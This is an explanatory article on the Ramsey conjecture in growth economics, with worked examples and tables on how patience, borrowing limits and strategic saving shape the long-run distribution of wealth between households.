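# Economic conditions that prevent the most patient agents from owning all wealth

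## Why standard theory says the most patient agent ends up with everything

In economics, a household's patience is how much weight it gives its future wellbeing relative to its present wellbeing. Patient households tend to save more than impatient ones, and over long periods this difference can determine who owns an economy's wealth. In the simplest models of saving, the most patient household ends up owning everything, however small its share at the start. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published an early form of this claim in 1928, and economists call it the Ramsey conjecture. They have since proved it for some model economies and found others in which it fails or holds only in part.

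The households in these models live forever. Economists usually interpret them as family lines in which each generation cares about the next and passes its property and debts on to it.

### The saving rule

An agent's discount rate, ρ, measures how much less it values wellbeing for each year of delay. Economists also call this the rate of time preference, and a more patient agent has a lower rate. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) gives the example of a rate of about 0.75% a year, at which an enjoyment now counts twice as much as the same enjoyment a hundred years later. At 3% a year, the weight on future wellbeing halves about every 23 years. Models that move in yearly steps use the discount factor β = 1/(1 + ρ), the weight on next year's wellbeing relative to this year's.

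The other quantity that matters is the net return r, the amount a unit of capital earns in a year after depreciation. In these models, r is also the interest rate on loans between households. Each household is a price taker, meaning it ignores its own effect on interest rates and wages.

Suppose a household puts off spending a dollar for a year. It will then have 1 + r dollars to spend, but it values the wellbeing they bring at only 1/(1 + ρ) of what the same wellbeing would be worth now. If r is above ρ, the household gains by waiting. It keeps postponing consumption until next year's is high enough, relative to this year's, that the smaller benefit of an extra dollar next year cancels the gain from waiting. Ramsey stated this condition in terms of marginal utility, the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Along the best plan, marginal utility falls at the rate r − ρ.

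To get from there to a growth rate, one needs to know how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. The standard assumption is that a 1% rise in consumption lowers it by γ%, where γ measures the dislike of uneven consumption. A household with a high γ wants nearly the same amount every year, and a high interest rate does little to change its mind. The saving rule follows:

growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ)/γ

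With r at 5% and γ at 1, a household with a discount rate of 2% raises its consumption by 3% a year, and one with a rate of 3% raises it by 2%. If r drops to 2.5%, the more patient household's consumption still grows by 0.5% a year, while the other's shrinks by 0.5%.

### Why the interest rate drops out

Take two households with the same γ and discount rates ρ1 and ρ2, where household 1 is the more patient. Subtract one growth rate from the other and r disappears, so the ratio of household 1's consumption to household 2's grows at

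(ρ2 − ρ1)/γ

a year. The interest rate can be high, low or negative, and it can change every year. Both households respond to it equally, so it never affects the gap between them. The version in yearly steps has the same property. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018), wealth multiplies each year by (βR)^(1/γ), where R is 1 + r, and dividing one household's factor by another's removes R.

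For discount rates of 2% and 3% and a γ of 1, the ratio grows by 1% a year and doubles in about 69 years. The ratio of the households' wealth grows at the same rate, because a household with a γ of 1 spends a fraction ρ of its wealth each year, where wealth includes the present value of its future wages. For the patient household's share to go from 1% to 99%, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 920 years. Starting from equal shares, the patient household needs about 460 years to reach 99%.

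A γ of 2 doubles these times. If the gap in discount rates is a tenth of a percentage point instead of a full point, they are ten times as long, and the rise from 1% to 99% takes longer than recorded history. With a gap of five points, it takes about 184 years. Hara (2019), in *Heterogeneous Impatience of Individual Consumers and Decreasing Impatience of the Representative Consumer*, describes the same pattern in a market with many consumers. The most patient consumer's share of consumption and wealth tends to one, and does so faster when the discount rates differ more.

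### Patience, saving rates and the taste for wealth

High returns speed up the concentration of wealth if households save fixed fractions of their income, as early growth models assumed. Suppose two owners live off capital alone, and one reinvests 60% of the return while the other reinvests 40%. At a return of 5%, their fortunes grow by 3% and 2% a year. At 10%, they grow by 6% and 4%, so the gap between their growth rates is twice as large and the ratio of their fortunes doubles in about 35 years.

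Households that follow the saving rule, by contrast, change their saving rates when the return changes. Ramsey worked out that such a household, if it lives off capital, saves the share (r − ρ)/(γr) of its capital income. With a γ of 1 and a return of 5%, discount rates of 2% and 3% produce the saving rates just used, 60% and 40%. At a return of 10%, the same two households would save 80% and 70%, and their fortunes would grow by 8% and 7%. The growth rates would still be one point apart because the less patient household raises its saving rate by more, which cancels the effect of the higher return on the gap. Whether high returns hasten dominance therefore depends on whether saving rates adjust.

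A high saving rate doesn't prove that a household is patient, either. Suppose the household with the 2% discount rate has a γ of 2 and the one with the 3% rate has a γ of 1. When r is 5%, the patient household's consumption grows by 1.5% a year and the impatient one's by 2%, so the less patient household saves more and grows faster. Below a return of 4%, the patient household grows faster, and only at exactly 4% do the two grow at the same rate. Drugeon, in *On the Impatience Foundations of Long-run Heterogeneity*, makes the general point that two households with different fixed rates of impatience can share a growth rate only under an implausible knife-edge condition on preferences and technology.

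How much this matters depends on whether the economy keeps growing. Where returns fall as capital accumulates, r eventually drops to the lowest discount rate in the population. Every household with a higher discount rate then loses wealth, and γ affects only how fast. With unbounded growth, r can stay high forever, and patience alone may not determine who ends up with all the wealth. Jensen found in *Unbounded Growth with Heterogenous Consumers* that when both discount factors and utility functions differ, the outcome can depend on the initial distribution of income.

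Some people may value wealth itself for the status or security it gives, apart from anything they will ever buy with it. This adds a bonus, b, to the return in the saving rule. Consumption then grows at (r + b − ρ)/γ, where b is the value of holding one more dollar for a year, relative to the value of spending it. A household with a discount rate of 3% and a bonus of 1.5 points will out-save one with a discount rate of 2% and no bonus, and will look more patient from outside although its discount rate is higher. But b may change with the size of the fortune, so the ratio formula, which assumes a fixed gap, no longer applies.

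### From Ramsey's conjecture to Bewley's proof

Ramsey's main question in his 1928 paper was how much of its income a nation should save. He thought discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and left it out of his central rule. He added discounting in the second half, and on the last two pages he let the discount rate differ from family to family.

His argument there concerns an economy in equilibrium. Each family needs some minimum income to survive and can reach "bliss", his term for the greatest conceivable wellbeing, with some larger but finite income. At an interest rate r, a family with a discount rate below r keeps raising its consumption until it reaches bliss, while a family with a discount rate above r keeps cutting its consumption until it reaches subsistence. Since consumption no longer changes in equilibrium, society consists of two classes, "the thrifty enjoying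 bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Total income must equal what the two classes consume, and this condition, together with the productivity of capital, determines the size of each class.

Ramsey's thrifty class includes every family with a discount rate below r, not just the most patient one, because patient families stop accumulating once they reach bliss, the point at which more consumption adds nothing to utility. Later models have no bliss point, so patient families keep accumulating. Capital becomes more plentiful and its return falls until r equals the lowest discount rate. Every less patient family then has a discount rate above r and runs down its wealth.

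According to Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, Ramsey's paper convinced few of the Cambridge economists of the 1930s, and economists forgot it for about 35 years. Mitra and Sorger (2013) point out in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that his reasoning covers only paths along which consumption and wealth are constant, so it does not show that an economy starting somewhere else would ever reach the division he described. Robert Becker proved a result about constant paths in 1980 for households that cannot borrow, and the economist Truman Bewley dealt with the whole path for households that can borrow.

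Bewley (1980, published in 1982), in *An Integration of Equilibrium Theory and Turnpike Theory*, studied a finite number of immortal consumers with complete markets. In complete markets, people can sell or insure every future income and every risk today, so only their total future earnings limit their borrowing. A "turnpike" is a route that well-planned economies approach wherever they start. In Bewley's model it leads to a state in which the most patient consumers own all the capital and do all the consuming, and the amount of capital depends on their discount factor alone. Le Van and Vailakis (2001), in *Existence of a competitive equilibrium in one sector growth model with heterogeneous agents and irreversible investment*, proved that if several consumers tie for the lowest discount rate, each keeps a positive, constant level of consumption.

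### How the impatient come to work for nothing

Someone who earns a wage every year can still end up with nothing to consume, because complete markets turn a wage into an asset. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, writes the household's budget as a single lifetime constraint in which the present value of everything it consumes cannot exceed its initial capital plus the present value of all its wages. The constraint does not reserve any year's wages for that year's consumption.

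Suppose a family line owns no capital, earns $50,000 a year forever, and has a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1. The interest rate has settled at 2%, the discount rate of the most patient household, and the family is too small to affect it. At that rate, its future wages are worth $2.5 million today. The family consumes 3% of its total wealth each year, so it starts by consuming $75,000 a year and borrows the $25,000 that its wages don't cover. Its consumption then falls by 1% a year.

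| Year | Consumption | Debt | Yearly interest on the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $75,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 50 | $45,500 | $984,000 | $19,700 |
| 100 | $27,600 | $1.58 million | $31,600 |
| 200 | $10,200 | $2.16 million | $43,200 |
| 400 | $1,400 | $2.45 million | $49,100 |

For about 40 years the family spends more than its wage. After that it spends less than its wage, but still borrows a little each year to cover part of the interest. The debt approaches $2.5 million, the level at which interest takes the entire wage. The family's descendants keep working and hand their full pay to the household that lent to their ancestors. Ramsey anticipated a milder version of this too. His simplest assumption was that an impatient person could borrow until the interest left just enough to stay alive.

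Drugeon and Wigniolle (2018), in *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents*, solve a complete example of such an economy, in which the interest rate and wages respond to how much everyone saves. They count all future wages as part of each agent's wealth, as in the table, and find that the wealth and consumption of every agent but one go to zero.

Whether an impatient household's consumption reaches zero or only approaches it depends on how much the household values its last bit of consumption. Le Van and Vailakis show that when markets are complete, households' discounted marginal utilities stay in fixed proportion. An impatient household's discount factor shrinks faster than a patient one's, so its marginal utility has to rise without limit to keep the proportion. If marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption nears zero, consumption falls forever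 but never reaches zero. If marginal utility has a ceiling, the proportion must break at some date, and the household consumes nothing from then on. In the example above, replacing a marginal utility of 1/c with 1/(c + 1,000), where c is consumption in dollars, would bring the family's consumption to zero after roughly 430 years. Mitra and Sorger report Bewley's result as zero consumption after a finite time. Le Van and Vailakis trace this to an implicit assumption in his proof that marginal utility is bounded.

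This result depends heavily on whether debts can be enforced across generations. Someone has to lend a family 40 or 50 years' wages and then collect from great-grandchildren who never signed anything. Such a lender would be hard to find, and no modern legal system would let one collect. The more patient agent also may not end up with everything when markets are incomplete. *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium* (Beker and Chattopadhyay, 2009) gives an example in which an agent has correct beliefs and is slightly more patient than its rival, but ends up consuming nothing.

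### Dominance of what, and by when

An agent or type is dominant when its share of capital, income or consumption, depending on the measure used, tends to one. In Bewley's economy, the most patient agents dominate by all three measures. They own all the physical capital and are owed everyone else's debts, so their net financial wealth exceeds the value of the capital stock.

The measures differ when people cannot sell their future wages, as in Becker's model. Suppose wages make up two-thirds of all income, everyone earns the same wage, and half of all households are equally patient while the rest are less patient. If the patient half owns all the capital, it receives one-third of total income from capital and another third from wages. It is then dominant by capital, with a 100% share, but not by income, with a 67% share.

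Economists' usage varies on this. Ramsey's sentence about the two classes describes how people live, so it is a claim about consumption. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, use "Ramsey conjecture equilibrium" for a state in which only the most patient own capital, whatever the others earn.

An agent's share of wealth can also vanish without the agent becoming poor. Drugeon and Wigniolle analyze a linear economy, where capital alone produces output and its return does not fall as it accumulates. Each agent's consumption then grows at its own constant rate, and the others become negligible only relative to the agent whose consumption grows fastest. With a return of 5%, a γ of 1 and discount rates of 2% and 3%, the less patient household's consumption grows by 2% a year. Its share of wealth takes 920 years to fall from 99% to 1%, and its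 consumption rises about a hundred-million-fold in that time.

A condition that protects the less patient *blocks* dominance, by a given measure, if the leading share settles below one or keeps moving without tending to one. It only *slows* dominance if the share still tends to one, but later. A higher γ, common to everyone, only slows dominance, because the ratio grows more gradually but never stops growing. A discount rate that rose with the household's own consumption could block it, because the two households' discount rates might become equal while both still owned something. The distinction is exact in theory but matters less in practice, since a process that takes 9,000 years protects the less patient for about as long as they could need.

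### An efficient outcome that nobody forced

No one in this model cheats or coerces anyone. Hayashi shows that the equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, so no other feasible allocation would make some household better off without making another worse off. If households start with equal capital and earn equal wages, the equilibrium is also envy-free at the outset, meaning that no household would swap its whole planned path of consumption for another's.

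The family in the table illustrates why. A household with the same wage, no capital and a discount rate of 2% would consume $50,000 every year forever. The impatient family could do the same, but it prefers to start at $75,000 and let its consumption decline. At its own discount rate, that path is worth as much as a steady $53,700 a year. A ban on borrowing against future wages would therefore hurt its founders as much as a permanent cut of about 7% in their consumption.

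Hayashi still finds the outcome troubling. Judging whole planned lives at the start does not settle whether the inequality that later appears is acceptable. And if the long-lived household is really a family, later generations pay for their ancestors' choices. A child born into the impatient family in year 100 inherits a debt of $1.58 million, despite having no say in which family it was born into or how patient its ancestors were.

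## Borrowing limits leave the impatient their wages but not their capital

The family in the earlier table lost its whole wage because it could sell that wage in advance. A borrowing limit of zero prevents this, so a household that runs out of capital has no debt to repay from its wages. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) shows that in the steady state of an economy with this limit, the most patient household still owns all the capital, but the others keep their wages.

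### Becker's model step by step

The economy has a fixed number of households that live forever. Each supplies one unit of labour a year and has its own fixed discount rate. The economy's only good can be eaten or used as capital. Firms hire labour and rent capital, paying for each unit what the last unit adds to output. Households take prices as given and correctly foresee future wages and returns. No household's wealth can fall below zero.

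Under the borrowing limit, a household can always buy capital to consume more later, but it can sell capital to consume more now only until it has none left. A household that owns capital therefore still follows the saving rule exactly, and its consumption grows at (r − ρ)/γ. A household at the limit may want to consume more now and less later, but it can't borrow, so it consumes its wage.

Suppose the economy is in a steady state, where everyone's consumption and capital are constant. The net return r can't be above the lowest discount rate, because the most patient household would then keep raising its consumption. It can't be below that rate either, because every household would then want to run down its capital. Capital could be constant only if everyone held none, but in Becker's model the first bit of capital in such an economy earns an enormous return. The net return must therefore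 equal the lowest discount rate.

Every other household has a discount rate above that return. If it owned any capital, it would be selling some of it, so in a steady state it owns none and consumes exactly its wage. Becker and Boyd describe this result as verifying Ramsey's conjecture. It verifies his prediction about who owns the capital, but not his prediction that the improvident live at subsistence, because Becker's propertyless households earn whatever their labour is worth, which can be much more than they need to survive.

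When r equals its discount rate, the patient household is content to hold any constant amount of capital. It ends up with the entire stock because the return equals that rate only when firms use a certain amount of capital, and nobody else will hold any of it. If two households tie for the lowest discount rate, they can divide the capital in any proportion.

### The two-household case

In an example economy, one household has a discount factor of 0.94 and another has 0.91, which correspond to discount rates of about 6.4% and 9.9%. Output is K^0.36 × L^0.64, where K is capital and L is labour, so the capital share is always 0.36. Capital depreciates by 5% a year.

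The steady-state net return is 1/0.94 − 1, or 6.38%. Capital also depreciates by 5% a year, so the last unit must produce 11.38% of its value each year. With k units of capital per worker, it produces 0.36 × k^(−0.64). Setting this equal to 0.1138 gives a k of about 6.04, or a total of 12.09 for the two workers. Output is then 3.82 a year. Replacing worn-out capital takes 0.60 of this, and the households consume the remaining 3.22. Workers receive 64% of output, so each earns 1.22.

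| | Patient household | Impatient household |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 12.09 | 0 |
| Wage | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Capital income after depreciation | 0.77 | 0 |
| Consumption | 1.99 | 1.22 |
| Share of consumption | 62% | 38% |

Nobody's wealth changes in a steady state, so each agent's share of consumption equals their share of income after depreciation. The borrowing limit prevents the most patient agents from taking all consumption and income, but not from owning all the capital.

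This calculation does not depend on the impatient household's discount factor. The household would end up in the same position with a factor of 0.5 or 0.939, but it would get there sooner with 0.5. Suppose a household with a factor of 0.91 and a γ of 1 starts with 6.04 units of capital and is too small to affect wages or returns, which are already at their steady-state levels. It consumes 2.22 in the first year, 81% more than its wage, and then cuts its consumption by 3.2% a year. Its capital runs out after 19 years. With a factor of 0.939, the capital would last about 270 years.

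The impatient households' 38% share of consumption depends on how many of them there are. Wages pay for 76% of all consumption, and the impatient receive half of all wages because they are half of the workers. If only one household in a hundred were patient, the other 99 would together consume 75% of the total, and the patient household would consume about 33 times as much as each of them. A higher capital share would reduce the impatient households' share in either case. The calculation also assumes that the patient household ignores its own effect on the return, which is implausible if it owns all the capital. If it took that effect into account, it might save less, and the impatient might then keep some capital.

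The patient household's saving benefits the impatient one, because the extra capital makes labour more productive and raises the wage 16% above the 1.05 it would be if both households had a discount factor of 0.91. In that economy, however, each household would also own 3.97 units of capital and would consume 1.44 in total. The impatient household consumes less than that, despite its higher wage, because it has already spent its capital.

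### The path in yearly steps

Like Ramsey's argument, Becker's 1980 result leaves open whether an economy that starts away from the steady state ever reaches it. Becker and Foias (1987), in *A characterization of Ramsey equilibrium*, studied this question in a discrete-time model. Without extra assumptions, they could prove only that each impatient household's capital keeps returning to zero, though the household may own some capital in between.

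An impatient household may start saving again if it expects a bad year. In the two-household case, with a γ of 1 and the return at its steady-state level, the impatient household would buy capital if it expected its wage to drop by more than 3.2% the next year. It would also save if it expected an unusually high return. The patient household is certain to end up owning all the capital only if wages and returns eventually stabilize.

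Becker and Foias found that an economy reaches its steady state if the total income of capital owners rises whenever the capital stock rises. This isn't automatic, because more capital lowers the return on each unit. The production function in the two-household case satisfies the condition, so that economy reaches the steady state in the table. In 2014, Becker, Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra weakened the condition, requiring only that the largest income any one household could have (all capital income plus one household's wage) rise with the capital stock. With many households, one wage is a tiny part of that sum, so the two conditions become almost the same.

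When the condition fails, the economy can cycle forever. Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, give a numerical example modeled on an earlier one by Becker and Foias. In it, two households can each borrow up to two periods' wages, and capital wears out completely in one period. Firms pay 8 units of output for each unit of capital when the capital stock is below 1, and half a unit when it is above 1. The stock alternates between 0.94 and 1.13, so total payments to capital alternate between 7.5 and 0.56. The patient household owns all the capital throughout. The impatient household's consumption varies almost fivefold, between 0.25 and 1.19.

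The example requires unusual preferences as well as unusual technology. The patient household's consumption alternates between 7.94 and 8.13, and its marginal utility must fall by three-quarters over that small rise. This requires a γ of about 59, while the usual assumption is 1 or a little more. The impatient household must be willing to stay at its debt limit even when the next period will be lean and the return very high. With a γ of 1, it would have to give the next period's wellbeing less than 3% of the weight it gives the current period's. The example proves that no general theorem can rule out cycles, but it is poor evidence that real economies have them.

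In 1995, Gerhard Sorger had already used the same kind of model to construct chaotic paths, which never settle down or repeat. In 2014, Becker, Dubey and Mitra gave an example of an inefficient equilibrium, in which total consumption could be higher in some period without being lower in any other. But they cite a 2012 proof that total consumption is efficient on any path where the patient household eventually owns all the capital for good, even though the borrowing limit binds.

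### Why continuous time gives a cleaner answer

Ramsey wrote his model in continuous time, where saving and production go on at every instant. Mitra and Sorger returned to this version in 2013 and proved results that the discrete-time theorists could not. The economy has one steady state and approaches it from any starting point. From some finite date on, the most patient household owns all the capital. Every equilibrium is efficient. Mitra and Sorger needed no condition on the income of capital owners to prove this.

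Ownership of the economy depends on whether the model divides time into periods, because the cycles depend on overshooting. In a model with periods, households decide how much capital to supply for the whole next period, and the return may collapse before anyone can respond. In continuous time, the capital stock can't jump. The return declines gradually as capital builds up, so the patient household can stop adding capital once the return has fallen to its discount rate.

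The length of the period matters for the same reason, and the two-household case can be used to see how much. At the end of a period, owners have the income from their capital and whatever is left of the capital itself. An extra unit of capital changes this total by

m × (1 − (1 − s)/σ) + (1 − d)

where m is what the last unit of capital produces in a period, s is the capital share, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital, and σ is 1 for the production function used above. If the expression is positive, more capital makes owners richer, as Becker and Foias require.

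With yearly periods, m is 0.114 and d is 0.05. The expression then turns negative near the steady state only if σ is below 0.07, which would mean that firms could hardly substitute capital for labour. If each period lasts 25 years, m is about 4.4 and d is 0.72, so any σ below 0.60 makes it negative, and some economists' estimates are lower than that. As the period shrinks towards zero, so do m and d, and the expression approaches 1 whatever σ is. Cycles can't occur where the condition holds, but its failure doesn't guarantee them. There is thus some reason to take cycles seriously if each period is a generation. For people who can revise their saving every month, Mitra and Sorger's version is the better guide.

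Whether capital converges can even depend on when wages are paid. Becker and colleagues report that Kirill Borissov proved convergence in a discrete-time model in which firms pay wages in advance. Borissov and Dubey then found that capital always converges, whatever the technology, if households can borrow against exactly one period's wage. This makes sense because borrowing next period's wage is much like receiving it early. If households can borrow against two periods' wages, cycles become possible again, as in the example above. Becker and colleagues left open which further assumptions would rule them out.

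### Looser credit makes the steady state more unequal

Becker and colleagues studied economies between the zero borrowing limit and complete markets by letting each household borrow up to the present value of its next N years of wages. Setting N to zero gives Becker's 1980 model, and as N goes to infinity the steady state approaches Bewley's.

The net return still equals the lowest discount rate, by nearly the same argument as before. If it were lower, every household would borrow as much as it could and no one would lend. Every household except the most patient again ends up at its limit, which is now a debt.

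Suppose N is 10. An impatient household at its limit has already sold its wages for the next ten years. Each year, it gives that year's wage to its lender and sells one more future wage, the one now due in ten years. A wage of 1.22 due in ten years is worth 1.22 × 0.94^10 today, or 0.66, and this is all the household has to live on. In general, the household consumes its wage multiplied by the patient household's discount factor to the power N.

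| Years of wages a household can borrow | Debt of the impatient household | Its consumption | Its share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 36% |
| 5 | 5.10 | 0.90 | 28% |
| 10 | 8.84 | 0.66 | 20% |
| 20 | 13.60 | 0.35 | 11% |
| 40 | 17.55 | 0.10 | 3% |

Capital, output and total consumption are the same in every row. The loans don't pay for machines, and in the long run they only move consumption from borrower to lender. Becker and colleagues measure the effect with the Gini coefficient of consumption, which is zero under perfect equality and can't exceed 0.5 with two households. It rises from 0.12 with no borrowing to 0.30 when the borrowing limit is ten years' wages, and moves towards 0.5 as the limit rises further. They connect this to the economist Irving Fisher's 1930 observation that the loan market redistributes wealth from impatient people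 to patient ones.

Wealth becomes more unequal too. When N is 10, the patient household owns 12.09 units of capital and is owed another 8.84, so its net wealth is 173% of the capital stock.

The totals stay constant on the assumption that discount rates never change. Becker and colleagues mention a proposal by Borissov and Lambrecht that inequality causes social conflict and makes everyone more impatient. If so, looser credit would also raise the lowest discount rate in the economy, and capital, output and total consumption would fall.

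### Whom a ban on borrowing protects

A borrowing limit is an odd way to protect poor people, since no household in the model wants the limit for itself and it binds exactly those who have no capital. The table of steady states omits the years in which borrowers spend what they borrow, so it makes the limit look better than it would to the people it first affects.

Suppose a household has a discount factor of 0.91, a γ of 1, no capital and a wage of 1.22, and is too small to affect the return of 6.38%. Lenders then offer to lend it up to ten years' wages. It immediately raises its consumption to 1.79, then cuts it by 3.2% a year. Consumption drops below 1.22 in year 12 and stays at 0.66 from year 31 onwards. Discounting from the first day, the household values the offer as much as a permanent 7% rise in consumption. But everyone who lives in it from year 31 onwards consumes 46% less than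 they would have without the loan.

The objection to the limit is strong if the household is one very long-lived person, who understands the terms, prefers the loan, and is worse off if the law forbids it. If the household is a family line, the limit protects the descendants who would have had to repay. The case for the limit depends on treating households as family lines.

The model also leaves out the best reasons to borrow. Its households never fall ill or lose their jobs, and they can't raise their wages by going to school. A real household that can't borrow may have to skip a meal or turn down training that would have paid for itself several times over. The model therefore understates the harm a strict limit does, and its steady states don't justify cutting poor people off from credit in general. They do give a reason to worry about loans that a family renews indefinitely and spends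 on nothing lasting. A mortgage is different because the limit applies to net wealth, which doesn't change when a family borrows to buy a house worth as much as the loan.

The borrowing limit arises wherever lenders can't collect from future wages, even if nobody designed it as a protection. It leaves the patient household worse off. With an N of 10, that household would consume 2.56 a year in the two-household case, compared with 1.99 when nobody can borrow.

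In Becker's model, the impatient sell their capital but keep their wages, because they can't sell future wages. They would also keep any capital they were forbidden to sell. Suppose every household had to keep at least 3 units of capital, as in a pension fund that pays out its returns but never its principal. The impatient household would hold exactly 3 units in the steady state and consume 1.41 a year, 44% of the total. The net return, the capital stock and total consumption would be the same as before. The household's founders would object to this restriction too, because they would rather have spent the 3 units.

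## Large savers who hold back to keep interest rates up

In Becker's steady state, one household owns all the capital but saves as if its saving did not affect the return. Price taking makes sense for a household with a millionth of the economy's capital, but a household that owned all of it would notice that the return falls when it saves more. Sorger (2002), in *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model*, dropped the price-taking assumption.

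In the two-household economy with discount factors of 0.94 and 0.91, the patient household ends up with 12.09 units of capital and a net return of 6.38%, which equals its discount rate. But its last unit earns it only 2.7%, after allowing for the effect on its own wage, because adding that unit lowered the return on all the others. The household would therefore do better to own less. *Status-Seeking and Catching Up in the Strategic Ramsey Model* (Özer, 2008) describes how the patient household supplies less capital, which raises the return and induces less patient households to hold capital too.

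### What one more unit of capital earns a large owner

Suppose the economy has H households, each supplying one unit of labour, and household h owns k_h of the K units of capital. If the household adds a unit of capital, it earns the gross return R = 1 + r on that unit. The extra unit also changes the return on all capital by R_K, a small negative number, so the household earns less on the k_h units it already owned. Wages rise because each worker has more capital to work with.

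The loss and the wage gain are closely related. Firms in this model pay out everything they produce, so whatever capital owners as a group lose when the return drops, workers as a group gain. Each of the H workers therefore gains K/H times the fall in the return. A household that owns more than the average amount of capital loses more as an owner than it gains as a worker, and a household that owns less comes out ahead. In a steady state, a household that owns capital must be indifferent between spending one more unit now and keeping it for another year, which requires

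1/β_h = R + R_K(k_h − K/H)

where β_h is its discount factor. Pichler and Sorger (2006), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model*, derive the saving condition behind this equation for households that fix their plans in advance. Özer and Sağlam (2016), in *Strategic Interaction and Catching Up*, obtain the same bracket in continuous time. For a price taker the last term is missing, and the equation can hold for only one discount factor at a time. With the last term, households with different discount factors can all satisfy it, because each owns a different amount of capital.

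Averaging the equation over all households removes the last term, since the average holding is K/H by definition. R then equals the average of 1/β_h, so the net return equals the average discount rate. With discount rates of 6.38% and 9.89%, the net return is 8.14%. The discount rate of every household that owns capital therefore has equal weight in determining the return, whereas in Becker's model only the most patient household's discount rate matters.

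In Pichler and Sorger's examples, holding back greatly reduces the capital stock when households differ in patience. If both households have a discount factor of 0.925, the economy holds 9.70 units of capital whether or not they are price takers. If the factors are 0.95 and 0.90, the stock rises to 14.21 with price takers but falls to 9.61 with households that fix their plans knowing their effect on prices. They also cite a proof from the work that became *Strategic saving decisions in the infinite-horizon model* (Sorger, 2008). The proof shows that, for the type of production function used here, spreading discount rates further apart around the same average leaves total capital unchanged, as long as the same number of households own some.

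At the benchmark, one more unit of capital lowers the return by 0.87 percentage points. The patient household owns 6.85 units, 2.02 more than the average, so it loses a net 1.75 points on its last unit and earns 6.38%, exactly its discount rate. The impatient household owns 2.02 units less than the average and saves partly to raise its own wage. It gains a net 1.75 points on its last unit, which makes that unit worth 9.89%, the household's discount rate.

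### Fixed plans and savers who react

The equation assumes that each household chooses its whole future path of capital at the start and takes everyone else's path as given. Economists call the result an open-loop equilibrium. No household wants to change its plan as long as the others keep to theirs. But if one household departed from its plan, the others would usually want to revise theirs, so their commitment to their original plans isn't credible.

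Pichler and Sorger therefore also computed a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each household sets its consumption by a rule based on how much capital everyone currently owns. They had to solve it numerically. The table compares the two equilibria with Becker's. The capital stocks are Pichler and Sorger's, and the other rows are calculated from them using a capital share of 0.36 and depreciation of 5%.

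| | Price takers | Plans fixed in advance | Savers react to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the patient household | 12.09 | 6.85 | 7.16 |
| Capital of the impatient household | 0 | 2.82 | 2.58 |
| Impatient household's share of capital | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| Net return | 6.4% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Wage | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Consumption of the impatient household | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Its share of consumption | 38% | 45% | 44% |

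Both strategic equilibria prevent the most patient household from owning all the capital, which the borrowing limit alone did not do. The impatient household also consumes about 10% more than in Becker's steady state, even though its wage is lower. Part of that difference reflects timing, because an impatient household that takes prices as given has already spent its capital by the time it reaches Becker's steady state.

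When savers react to each other, the patient household owns more and the impatient one less than under fixed plans, because each household's saving partly displaces the other's. If the patient household adds a unit, the impatient one owns a little less in response, so the return falls by less than it would under fixed plans. The patient household therefore has less reason to hold back. The impatient household has more reason to hold back, because if it saves more, the patient household cuts its own holdings, which raise the impatient household's wage. At the holdings in the last column, the fixed-plan equation would give a return of 6.1% on the patient household's last unit, which is 0.3 points below its discount rate. The impatient household's reaction makes up the difference.

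γ, the dislike of uneven consumption, affects the steady state when households react to each other, but not when their plans are fixed, because it changes how quickly each household responds to the other. The effect is small. When Pichler and Sorger tried values from 1 to 5 for each household, the impatient one's capital stayed between 2.42 and 2.77 units. In every case they computed, the more patient household owned more, even with discount factors as close as 0.92501 and 0.92499. They also found that a large household always does better by working full time than by withholding labour to push up the wage.

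An impatient household can still run out of capital on the way to the steady state. In one example, the patient household has a discount factor of 0.95 and starts with 15.5 units of capital, while the impatient one has a discount factor of 0.90 and starts with 1 unit. Together they own far more than the 9.8 units that the economy holds in the long run, so the return is low. Both reduce their holdings, and the impatient household reaches zero first. As the patient household continues to reduce its holdings, the return rises until the impatient household starts saving again and ends up with about 1.1 units.

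These results come from numerical examples with two households, so they don't prove that reactions always have such mild effects. *Wealth distribution and aggregate time-preference* (Pichler and Sorger, 2009), the published version of the work, confirms the main finding that less patient households also own wealth in the steady state.

### Why identical households don't hold back

Two households with the same discount factor end up with exactly as much capital as price takers would, even though each knows that its saving moves the return a lot. Each owns the average amount of capital, so when the return falls, higher wages make up for the capital income it loses, and the last term of the equation is zero. Pichler and Sorger prove this result for fixed plans and, when savers react, for any stable steady state in which the households are equal. Market power leads a household to hold back only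 if it owns a larger share of the capital than of the labour.

This depends on households counting the effect on their wages. In his 2002 paper, Sorger let households see their effect on the return but had them take wages as given, which removes K/H from the equation. Households then hold back much more. In the benchmark economy, the return would rise to 14.3% and the capital stock would fall to 5.29 units, less than half its price-taking level. Even identical households would hold back. It is hard to justify assuming that a household notices one effect of its saving and misses the other, so the later version is the better model of owners who also work. The 2002 condition is right for an owner who earns no wages, because the only effect to consider is the lower return.

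Robert Becker extended Sorger's examples in 2004 and found the exact condition under which the most patient household still ends up with all the wealth. In *Strategic Ramsey equilibrium dynamics* (2007), Becker and Foias studied how such economies change over time. Both studies used models with two households.

Özer and Sağlam prove that equally patient households who know their effect on prices end up with equal wealth, whatever they start with. By the same equation, the richer household earns less on its last unit of capital than the poorer one, so it saves less until their wealth is equal. If the households were price takers, they would stay unequal forever, since any division of the capital would be a steady state.

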